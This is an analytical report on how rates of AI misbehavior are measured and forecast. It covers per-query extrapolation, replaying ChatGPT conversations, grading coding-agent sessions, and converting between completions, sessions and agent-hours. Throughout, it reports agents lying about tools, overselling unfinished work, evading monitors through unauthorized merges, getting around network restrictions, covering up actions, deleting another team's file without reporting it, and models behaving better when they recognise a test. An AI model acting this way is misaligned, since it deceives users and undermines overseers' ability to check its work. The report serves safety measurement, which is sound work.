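A company could estimate how often a model would give its employees wrong answers by measuring the share of their questions it fails to answer correctly and multiplying that share by the published hallucination rate. If Argon answered 90% of the questions correctly, its published rate of 4% would give an estimate of 0.4 wrong answers per 100 questions. The estimate assumes that Argon would be as cautious with the employees' questions as it was with the test's, but its measured rate has varied a lot between two versions of the test. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or erroneous ones. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on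 the old set and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. At Argon's old rate, the company's estimate would be 1.5 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 0.4. Flawed questions may have caused some of Argon's apparent errors, since marking right answers wrong has the largest effect on a model with few real errors.

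## Forecasts of misbehavior per query and per turn

Before releasing a model, a company wants to know how often it will misbehave in public use. Researchers at Anthropic have tried extrapolating from a small test to many more queries, and OpenAI has tried replaying old ChatGPT conversations with the new model. Both methods use a small unit of exposure, the query or the turn, and depend on the test units being similar to those in later use.

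### The chance that one query succeeds

A safety test usually sends each query once and records whether the model misbehaved. If the model never misbehaves on 1,000 queries, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior. A query that a model almost always refuses may still elicit the behavior once in 10,000 tries.

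Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one event if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the usual formula for converting a rate into the probability of at least one occurrence, except that each query has its own probability. If 10,000 queries each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the aggregate risk (the chance that at least one succeeds) is 63%.

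### From the top ten to the top one

A test of 1,000 queries probably doesn't include the most dangerous query in 100,000, so its elicitation probability has to be extrapolated. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

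Here 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Once they have *a* and *b*, they set *n* to the number of queries expected in deployment, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

The line has a simple meaning in powers of ten. Each time *n* grows tenfold, the exponent of the top probability shrinks by the same fraction. In this invented example, the exponent falls from 6 to 4 within the test, so each further step multiplies it by two thirds:

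| Query's rank | Source | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | Measured | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | Measured | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | Forecast | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | Forecast | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

No query in the test succeeded more than about once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that succeeds once in 60 tries.

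Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the line will be straight for many distributions but not all. Jones and colleagues expect a straight line here partly by analogy with how models improve during training. The forecast is also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, since it depends on only ten of them.

### How far the forecasts reached

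The main tests used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. Jones and colleagues used a test set of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold.

They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They report the average errors on a log scale, and the table converts them into multiples.

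| Forecast | Error with the top ten | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behavior frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 19-fold | 333-fold |

Some very large misses must have raised the average error to 47-fold, since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The probabilities were also tiny, because the model had to produce one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key term, the average error was about 1.5-fold. The method also erred on the safe side more often than the bell curve, underestimating the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72%.

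Jones and colleagues think the same line could extend to billions of queries. But extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a million-fold increase, and they haven't tested anything close to that.

### Queries that aren't independent draws

The calculation assumes that test queries and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. In the tests on dangerous substances, every query in that distribution was an attempt to get the information. The forecast therefore uses at-risk exposure, so 100,000 queries means 100,000 attempts, not 100,000 ordinary messages. The company has to estimate the demand rate separately.

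Repeated queries weaken the assumption that draws are independent. Suppose people send 100,000 attempts but copy queries from one another, so each distinct query appears ten times. There are then only 10,000 distinct draws, and in the invented example the worst query succeeds once in 460 tries instead of once in 60. A forecast that counted all 100,000 attempts as separate draws would overstate the worst-query risk.

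Users who learn from their failures have the opposite effect. Someone who finds the query that succeeds once in 60 tries and sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting the information at least once. Concentrating on the queries that work best also raises the expected number of events above the forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only attackers who don't adapt. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small public trial. This would help if the mix of queries has changed, but people could still adapt after release.

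In another set of tests, each draw was a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a whole application, rather than a user's query. The behavior was choosing a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in worst-query risk was much smaller, at about 1.14-fold. But the worst system prompt in 100,000 corresponds to one application in 100,000, and if popular, that application could account for far more than one conversation in 100,000.

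### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, begins with conversations that people have already had. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
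3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have another model grade that response, and only that response, for each kind of misbehavior.
5. Report the number of flagged responses per 100,000 turns.

After release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates. They studied about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task.

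Using real conversations also makes the test harder for the model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would have a misleadingly low misbehavior rate on conventional tests.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

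OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Half of the forecasts did worse, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Here are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns, with those of its predecessor for comparison:

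| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

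Williams and colleagues had registered a hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66), so the hypothesis failed. The score measured how surprising the observed counts were under each forecast, which gives common behaviors a lot of influence. With fabricated facts, the most common category, excluded, the simulation would have had the better average score. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were also close to GPT-5.2's, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat.

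The simulation was more useful when rates did change. Among nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, made of prompts that had previously caused trouble, got seven right. The simulation missed only the rise in sexual content from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, where it had predicted a fall. Across all tracked categories, including misaligned behavior such as lying about tools, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

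The results for the earlier releases are retrospective, and the researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They also corrected two errors afterward. One was entering the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was.

To find the source of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations in simulation and had GPT-5.4 respond again. Any difference from its real behavior then had to come mainly from the simulation, such as a tool that worked differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

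The rate per turn still depends on the mix of conversations. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. A rate per turn therefore needs to be reported with dates as well as a model name.

### Rates too low to measure

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 turns would contain one event on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, the same rate would mean 90,000 events a week.

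The limit is higher for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought to track. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. They assume only that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and a behavior would need a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 for them to be confident that it appeared that often. They could therefore have missed a behavior that occurred once in 100,000 turns.

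Deployment Simulation generates one response per sampled turn, so a conversation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous answer will usually look the same as one with no chance. The paper suggests oversampling conversations in which misbehavior is more likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Jones and colleagues address the same problem by measuring how close each query comes to eliciting misbehavior.

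### Long conversations count for more

Choosing turns uniformly weights each conversation by its number of turns. For example, if 900 conversations have 2 turns and 100 have 50, the long ones are 10% of the conversations but contain 74% of the turns (5,000 of 6,800). If the model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 turns in the short conversations and 40 of every 100,000 in the long ones, the rate for a randomly chosen turn is 32 per 100,000. This is the right rate for estimating the total number of events. The rate for the last turn of a randomly chosen conversation is only 13 per 100,000.

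OpenAI appears to have used both kinds of sampling. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes sampling uniformly among conversations and regenerating the last response in each, but reports its forecasts per 100,000 turns, such as 8.6 for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol. If that description is exact, short conversations count for more than they would in a true rate per turn. Comparing the 8.6 with GPT-5.4's 63.4 doesn't measure how much GPT-5.6 Sol improved, because OpenAI changed its simulation substantially between releases. The same changes kept OpenAI from fairly checking its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

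### Behavior that builds up

Regenerating one response also leaves the old model's earlier replies in place. A new model might flatter users a little more in every reply, so that by the tenth turn they have begun to treat it as their only friend. The simulation would have the new model write only the tenth reply, after nine from the old one, so the dependence might never develop. The simulation can also overstate misbehavior, if the old model's mistakes lead the new one into errors it wouldn't have made by itself.

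Emotional reliance was about three times as common with GPT-5.4 as forecast. GPT-5.4's earlier replies may have contributed, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, since replaying the old model's conversations accounted for errors of at most about 2.5-fold. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments.

Grading only one response can also miss harm, because a conversation may be harmful as a whole even if a grader finds nothing wrong with any single reply. In a post about long-running models, OpenAI writes that an evaluation should reflect the length of real action sequences. It also tests mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in longer conversations with simulated users, grading every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these tests can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges.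 But the simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results don't give a rate for ordinary use.

### From turns to conversations

GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns. If every conversation had 10 turns and the lies were independent, 2.05% of conversations would contain at least one. If the model instead lied in every turn of a conversation or in none, the share would be 0.21%.

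| Assumption | Affected conversations per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent turns | 2,049 |
| Three events in each affected conversation | 689 |
| Fully clustered | 207 |

Unequal conversation lengths widen the range of possible per-conversation rates. In the earlier mix of 2-turn and 50-turn conversations, 1,355 per 100,000 conversations would be affected if events occurred independently across turns. If all the events filled entire 50-turn conversations, 28 per 100,000 would be affected.

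Deployment Simulation can't narrow this range because it regenerates only one response per sampled conversation, so it can't be used to tell whether a second event would have followed the first. The advantage of this design is that clustering within conversations has little effect on the margin of error for the rate per turn, since hardly any of a few hundred thousand turns sampled from billions will share a conversation. To get a rate per conversation, OpenAI would have to grade every turn in a sample of complete conversations, which it could do after release.

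### Which product the rate describes

Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API that other companies use to build on the models. Their rate of 63 harassing responses per 100,000 turns is therefore weak evidence of the rate for a customer service bot built on the API. It may not represent all ChatGPT use either, because people may choose Temporary Chats for subjects they don't want recorded.

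OpenAI has also simulated its own employees' coding work, where the unit is effectively the task. The GPT-6 Astra card reports 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is about 63 per 100,000 tasks, numerically close to GPT-5.4's harassment rate per 100,000 turns. The two rates are not comparable, because one response in a coding task can involve many separate actions. OpenAI also cautions against treating these internal results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

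### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with OpenAI's measurements of real use.

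| Source of conversations | Average error |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT use | 1.75-fold |
| WildChat | 2.44-fold |

Conversations two or three years old usually gave rates of the right order of magnitude. Predictions from WildChat also ranked the better of two models first 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is informative over many comparisons, but a single comparison is weak evidence that one model is safer.

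Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate in tests using WildChat and in actual use, even though the WildChat conversations came from older models that didn't do this. For six categories related to work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background, errors in the WildChat estimates were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

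Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misaligned behavior. Without it, the average error across the misaligned behavior categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because it is hard to tell whether a model is hiding doubts without reading its reasoning.

The WildChat tests sampled whole conversations and regenerated the last response, while OpenAI's main method samples turns. About 67% of the WildChat sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside evaluator could sample turns instead, which would properly weight longer conversations by their number of turns, but a collection with few long conversations would still provide little evidence about them.

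WildChat is most useful for comparing models from different companies, because every model can answer the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. They aren't sure whether WildChat detects high-stakes problems or whether both tests mostly measure general quality. Their judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favored other OpenAI models.

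An outsider can compare companies on a shared set of prompts without knowing how much people use each product. Estimating the number of events still requires usage data.

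## Coding agents: sessions, runs and hours

A session with a coding agent can be a single question about one file or a full day's work on a large program. The session is a convenient unit because each one produces a single log that a grader can read from start to finish. But a rate per session is hard to interpret without knowing how much work a typical session contains.

### How Transluce graded 8,600 sessions

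*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for two kinds of misbehavior. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than the log supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, such as by merging code into a project's main version. Some sessions came from Zhang's colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organization. The rest came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection built from the logs of developers who work in public and agreed to share them.

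An AI model, Claude Opus 5, graded each session on whether the behavior was present, whether that judgment was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing malicious intent) or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. Zhang tested the grader's instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases it marked severe, and rewrote the instructions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. These checks mostly targeted false alarms, so the grader may have missed more severe cases than it wrongly included.

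| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 (about 95 sessions) | 1.8% of 4,788 (about 86) |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 (0 or 1) | 0.1% of 3,627 (2 to 5) |

The session counts in parentheses are calculated from rounded percentages. Each session gets at most one flag however often the agent misbehaves, so these counts don't measure the number of events. In one example from Transluce's published grading instructions, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got an empty answer each time, and made up a choice for the user each time. That is one severe session, but it could also be counted as sixteen events. Under the same instructions, the grader judges the agent at its worst moment, so a later correction doesn't remove a flag, and a longer session has more chances to get one.

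Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, nonrandom set of sessions. A model that developers use for long rewrites could have a higher rate per session than one they use for quick fixes, even if both had the same rate per turn.

The same caution applies to the gap between SWE-chat and Transluce, where developers may use different models for different work. Session length alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Severe overselling was roughly 18 times as common in SWE-chat, so at equal risk per turn, its sessions would have to be about 18 times as long.

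Sessions from the same project may also resemble each other. According to Baumann and colleagues, about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from one project, run by the company whose tool records the logs. If all 4,990 sessions were independent, the 95% margin of error around 1.9% would be about 0.4 percentage points. With an average of 24 sessions per project and a correlation of 0.1 between sessions in the same project, the margin would be about 0.7 points.

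### From sessions to turns, tool calls and hours

SWE-chat's first release, from April 2026, is similar in size to the sample Zhang graded. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives its exact size as 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. Baumann and colleagues count about 63,000 user prompts in the same release. If Zhang's sessions were of typical length, the 1.9% for monitor evasion converts as follows:

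| Exposure unit | Average per session | Flagged sessions per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | 1.9 per 100 |
| Turn (one user prompt and the work that follows) | 10.8 | 1.8 per 1,000 |
| Tool call | 61 | 3.1 per 10,000 |
| Log entry | 460 | 4.1 per 100,000 |

Each rate is a lower bound on how often events occur, because some sessions contain several. In the last row, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* uses "transcript turns" to mean log entries, which include progress updates and tool output as well as messages. Treating these entries as ordinary turns would give a rate about 43 times too low.

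The number of tool calls per session also seems to be rising. By September 2026, SWE-chat had 5.6 times as many tool calls as in April but only a little over three times as many sessions. That suggests an average of up to 114 tool calls per session, compared with 61 in April. If the share of sessions containing severe monitor evasion stayed at 1.9%, the rate per tool call would have fallen by almost half.

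Converting to hours is harder, because Baumann and colleagues don't give an average session length. A rate of 1.9% per session would be 114 flagged sessions per 1,000 hours if sessions lasted 10 minutes, but 19 if they lasted an hour.

Turn lengths narrow the range somewhat. On average, the agent worked for 6.3 minutes after a request to write code and 3.5 minutes after a request to explain or test it. At 10.8 turns per session, that is 38 to 68 minutes of work per session, or 17 to 30 flagged sessions per 1,000 agent-hours. But the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted only about 20 seconds. Using the median would give less than 4 minutes of work per session and more than 300 flagged sessions per 1,000 agent-hours.

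The average is the right figure for this conversion because total time equals the number of turns multiplied by their average length. The median leaves out the effect of a few very long turns. Even the estimate from averages is rough, since it combines figures from two releases of SWE-chat and the averages may cover a wider range of sessions than the median.

### Completions, transcripts and training episodes

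Anthropic uses a much smaller unit, the completion, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is usually the model's output for one request from the software running it. A coding agent's software typically sends another request after each tool result, so a single turn can contain dozens of completions.

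The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* also uses other denominators, and in one case none at all:

| Behavior | Reported frequency |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Starting another agent with overly loose permissions | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Covering up its own actions | Under 1 in a million Claude Code transcripts |
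| Trying to manipulate an AI judge of its work | Fewer than 10 instances |
| Trying to get past network restrictions in training | About 0.05% of training episodes |
| Succeeding in getting past them | About 0.01% of training episodes |

The 0.01% limit for getting around restrictions is 190 times lower than Zhang's 1.9% for monitor evasion, but the gap per session depends on how many completions a session has and how attempts are spread across sessions. If a session has 61 completions, one for each tool call in the average SWE-chat session, and each completion has an independent 0.01% chance of an attempt, 0.6% of sessions would contain at least one, about a third of Zhang's rate. With 500 completions per session, the figure would be 4.9%. If the attempts came in bursts, with dozens in the same session, far fewer sessions would be affected. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty by reporting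 the share of sessions with at least one attempt.

Anthropic's limits for clear dishonesty (2 per million completions) and cover-ups (1 per million transcripts) look similar only because they use different units. At 61 completions per transcript, the limit for cover-ups is 1 per 61 million completions, about 120 times lower than the limit for dishonesty.

Limits of this kind also make it hard to follow a behavior over time. In the card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That wording would be the same whether the rate had risen from 0.0001% to 0.009% or fallen by the same amount. The figures for Mythos Preview also appear to combine several versions of the model, and nearly all of the significant incidents involved earlier versions, so the final version's rates may be well below the limits.

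### Runs designed to tempt an agent

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, measures cheating per run. An agent gets an ordinary task in a situation where it could cheat, and the published rate is the share of runs in which it did, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

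*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a rate of 62.8%, and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Faisal describes the 0.8% as a share of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario.

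Averaging over scenarios gives each one equal weight, however common it is in practice. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs of each of the 25. The first model would be safe for a company whose work never resembles that one scenario, but the second could cheat on any of the company's tasks.

In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages intended to make models break their rules. Of those messages, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The successes came from 1,179 people (26% of participants), who averaged 133 each. The average participant made over 1,200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made that many would be almost certain to succeed at least once. Skill, persistence and the reuse of tricks that work probably explain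 much of why successes were clustered among a minority of participants.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

A reader comparing these figures might conclude that Anthropic's internal agents are the safest, followed by public coding sessions and then most of the models in Gray Swan's tests.

| Publisher | Rate | Exposure unit | Kind of use | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 0.01% | Completion | Internal use | Getting around restrictions |
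| Transluce | 1.9% | Session | Developers' public projects | Severe monitor evasion |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% to 62.8% | Run | Scenarios with a chance to cheat | Cheating |

Converting the units would remove only one of the differences. Zhang counted only severe cases. Anthropic counted attempts to get around restrictions, including many that failed. Gray Swan counted cheating in situations that gave the agent an opportunity to cheat, so its rates are closer to a safety valve's probability of failure on demand than to a rate in ordinary use.

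Suppose one in 50 real tasks offers a temptation like those in Gray Swan's scenarios. A model that cheats in 8% of the test runs would cheat in 0.16% of real tasks. If one in five tasks offered such a temptation, the rate would be 1.6%, close to Zhang's. Gray Swan's test can't measure how common these temptations are in real tasks, and Zhang's data don't include how often an agent had an opportunity to cheat and didn't.

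Zhang's rates also include sessions with little opportunity for severe misbehavior. In 23% of sessions in the April release, the agent wrote none of the code that developers committed (saved to their projects). In those sessions, it mostly answered questions, fixed bugs or managed files. If no severe monitor evasion occurred in them, the rate in the remaining sessions would be 2.5%.

Rates are easier to convert when a grader labels more than one kind of unit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor that labels each run as a whole and the individual actions within it. Dividing the number of flagged actions by the number of flagged runs shows how much the misbehavior clusters, without assuming independence. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating.

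### What an agent-hour measures

Agent-hours give a long session more weight than a short one, and a run that someone interrupts still contributes the time before the interruption. But hours are sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with how well an agent behaves. In each row below, agents complete the same 100 tasks with the same two events:

| How someone counts the time | Hours | Events per 1,000 hours |
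|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of work per task | 50 | 40 |
| A faster model needs 15 minutes per task | 25 | 80 |
| 30 minutes of work plus 30 minutes waiting for a person | 100 | 20 |
| Five agents work at once, and the clock runs once for all five | 10 | 200 |

The definition of an agent-hour rules out the last two rows, because it excludes time spent waiting for a person and counts each agent separately. The faster model still looks twice as bad, although it does the same work with the same number of events. That difference can matter for supervision, because a person watching the faster model would face twice as many events per hour, but it is misleading for a company with a fixed amount of work.

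Some kinds of waiting are also hard to classify. Baumann and colleagues exclude idle periods longer than two minutes from session time, and separately add up the time from each prompt to the agent's final response. An agent that waits for a 20-minute software test adds 20 minutes to the second total, although it may do nothing in that time that could go wrong. Similarly, if one agent directs four others for an hour, the session can count as one agent-hour or five.

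Very long turns contribute a disproportionate share of agent-hours. In Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, 90% of turns ended within a minute and a half, but one in 1,000 lasted at least 55 minutes, or 165 times the median. Baumann and colleagues call these turn lengths broadly consistent with the trends in Anthropic's 2026 study of how long Claude Code works unattended. But the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of SWE-chat turns, a much smaller share than Anthropic reported.

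Users interrupted the agent in another 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, which complicates hourly rates. The usual method counts an interrupted run's time up to the interruption, as a medical study does for a patient who leaves early. This works if people interrupt for reasons unrelated to what the agent is doing, such as going to lunch. If they interrupt because they see the agent about to do something harmful, the most dangerous runs end early. The hourly rate will then be lower than for an agent working alone, and could seriously understate the risk of leaving the agent unattended overnight.

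### Clock time and human time

METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Baumann and colleagues report that METR's estimate for Claude Code is about 12 hours. Those 12 hours are the person's working time, and the agent might finish such a task in less than one.

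Suppose an agent spends one hour on each of 1,000 tasks that would take a person 12 hours each, and misbehaves once in total. Its rate is one event per 1,000 agent-hours, or one per 12,000 hours of human work. If a new version takes half an hour per task and also misbehaves once, the rate per agent-hour doubles but the rate per hour of human work stays the same.

Human time is therefore better for comparing a fast model with a slow one. It also allows a comparison with employees, if someone has counted how often they do the same thing. But nobody times a person on most of the tasks that users give an agent, so human time has to be estimated. An estimate that is double the true time halves the calculated rate.

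### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's data to propose a simple model of how success depends on task length. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *t* is the length of the task, both in human time, then

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

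An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The horizon *h* works like a half-life, so the hazard rate is ln 2 divided by *h*, or about 0.69 per hour here. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result.

The model fitted METR's research-engineering tasks reasonably well, but Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter *k*:

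chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With *k* equal to 1, this is Ord's original model. With *k* below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and with *k* above 1, it rises. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone wouldn't have been persuasive. What convinced Ord was that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model Hamilton analyzed, generally near 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37. This makes a large difference for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon, even when the horizon is one hour in every case:

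| Length of task for a person | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | *k* = 0.37 (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Even the better-fitting curve is unreliable for very short tasks. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. The longest task an agent could complete 99% of the time is 20 times as long under the log-logistic as under the Weibull, and Ord concludes that the true length is deeply uncertain.

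The hazard can also fall without the agent becoming more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent starts 50 easy tasks, each with a 10% chance of failing in each hour, and 50 hard ones, each with a 50% chance. In the first hour, 30% of the tasks fail. Most of the remaining tasks are easy, so the failure rate among the remaining tasks drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third. The overall hazard falls even though each task's hazard is constant.

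### Would misbehavior follow the same curve?

Ord's models describe failure at a task, which isn't the same as misbehavior. An agent can fail without misbehaving, or succeed by cheating. It can also misbehave several times in a run, while Ord's model allows a run to fail only once.

The shape of the curve would still matter a great deal for predicting misbehavior in longer sessions. Suppose 1.9% of one-hour sessions contain severe monitor evasion. The share of ten-hour sessions containing it would be 17% if the hazard were constant, 7% if the hazard fell with a *k* of 0.6, and 45% if it rose with a *k* of 1.5.

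The risk is probably uneven within a session. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions were most common when it lacked the access it needed, or when an outage or bug kept it from finishing. A longer session may run into more of these obstacles, but the risk depends on the obstacles rather than the session's length. Some checks also come near the end of a task. Baumann and colleagues found that agents' last actions before responding were most often version-control commands, which save or publish code. An unauthorized merge is probably more likely at that point than while the agent is reading files.

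Testing only short sessions could miss misbehavior that depends on session length. Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours and didn't catch the most concerning behaviors that appeared later. Anthropic gives several reasons for this, including that its automated tester had trouble simulating very long sessions and that many of the worst behaviors are rare. The trouble with long sessions would be a reason to run longer tests, and the rarity of the behaviors would be a reason to run more of them.

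Researchers could use SWE-chat to check whether the hazard of misbehavior is constant across long and short sessions. Each session has only one flag, so the grader would first have to mark each instance of misbehavior and when it occurred. The comparison should also separate simple requests from difficult ones, because a difference between kinds of work could otherwise look like an effect of time.

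### Completed tasks and abandoned runs

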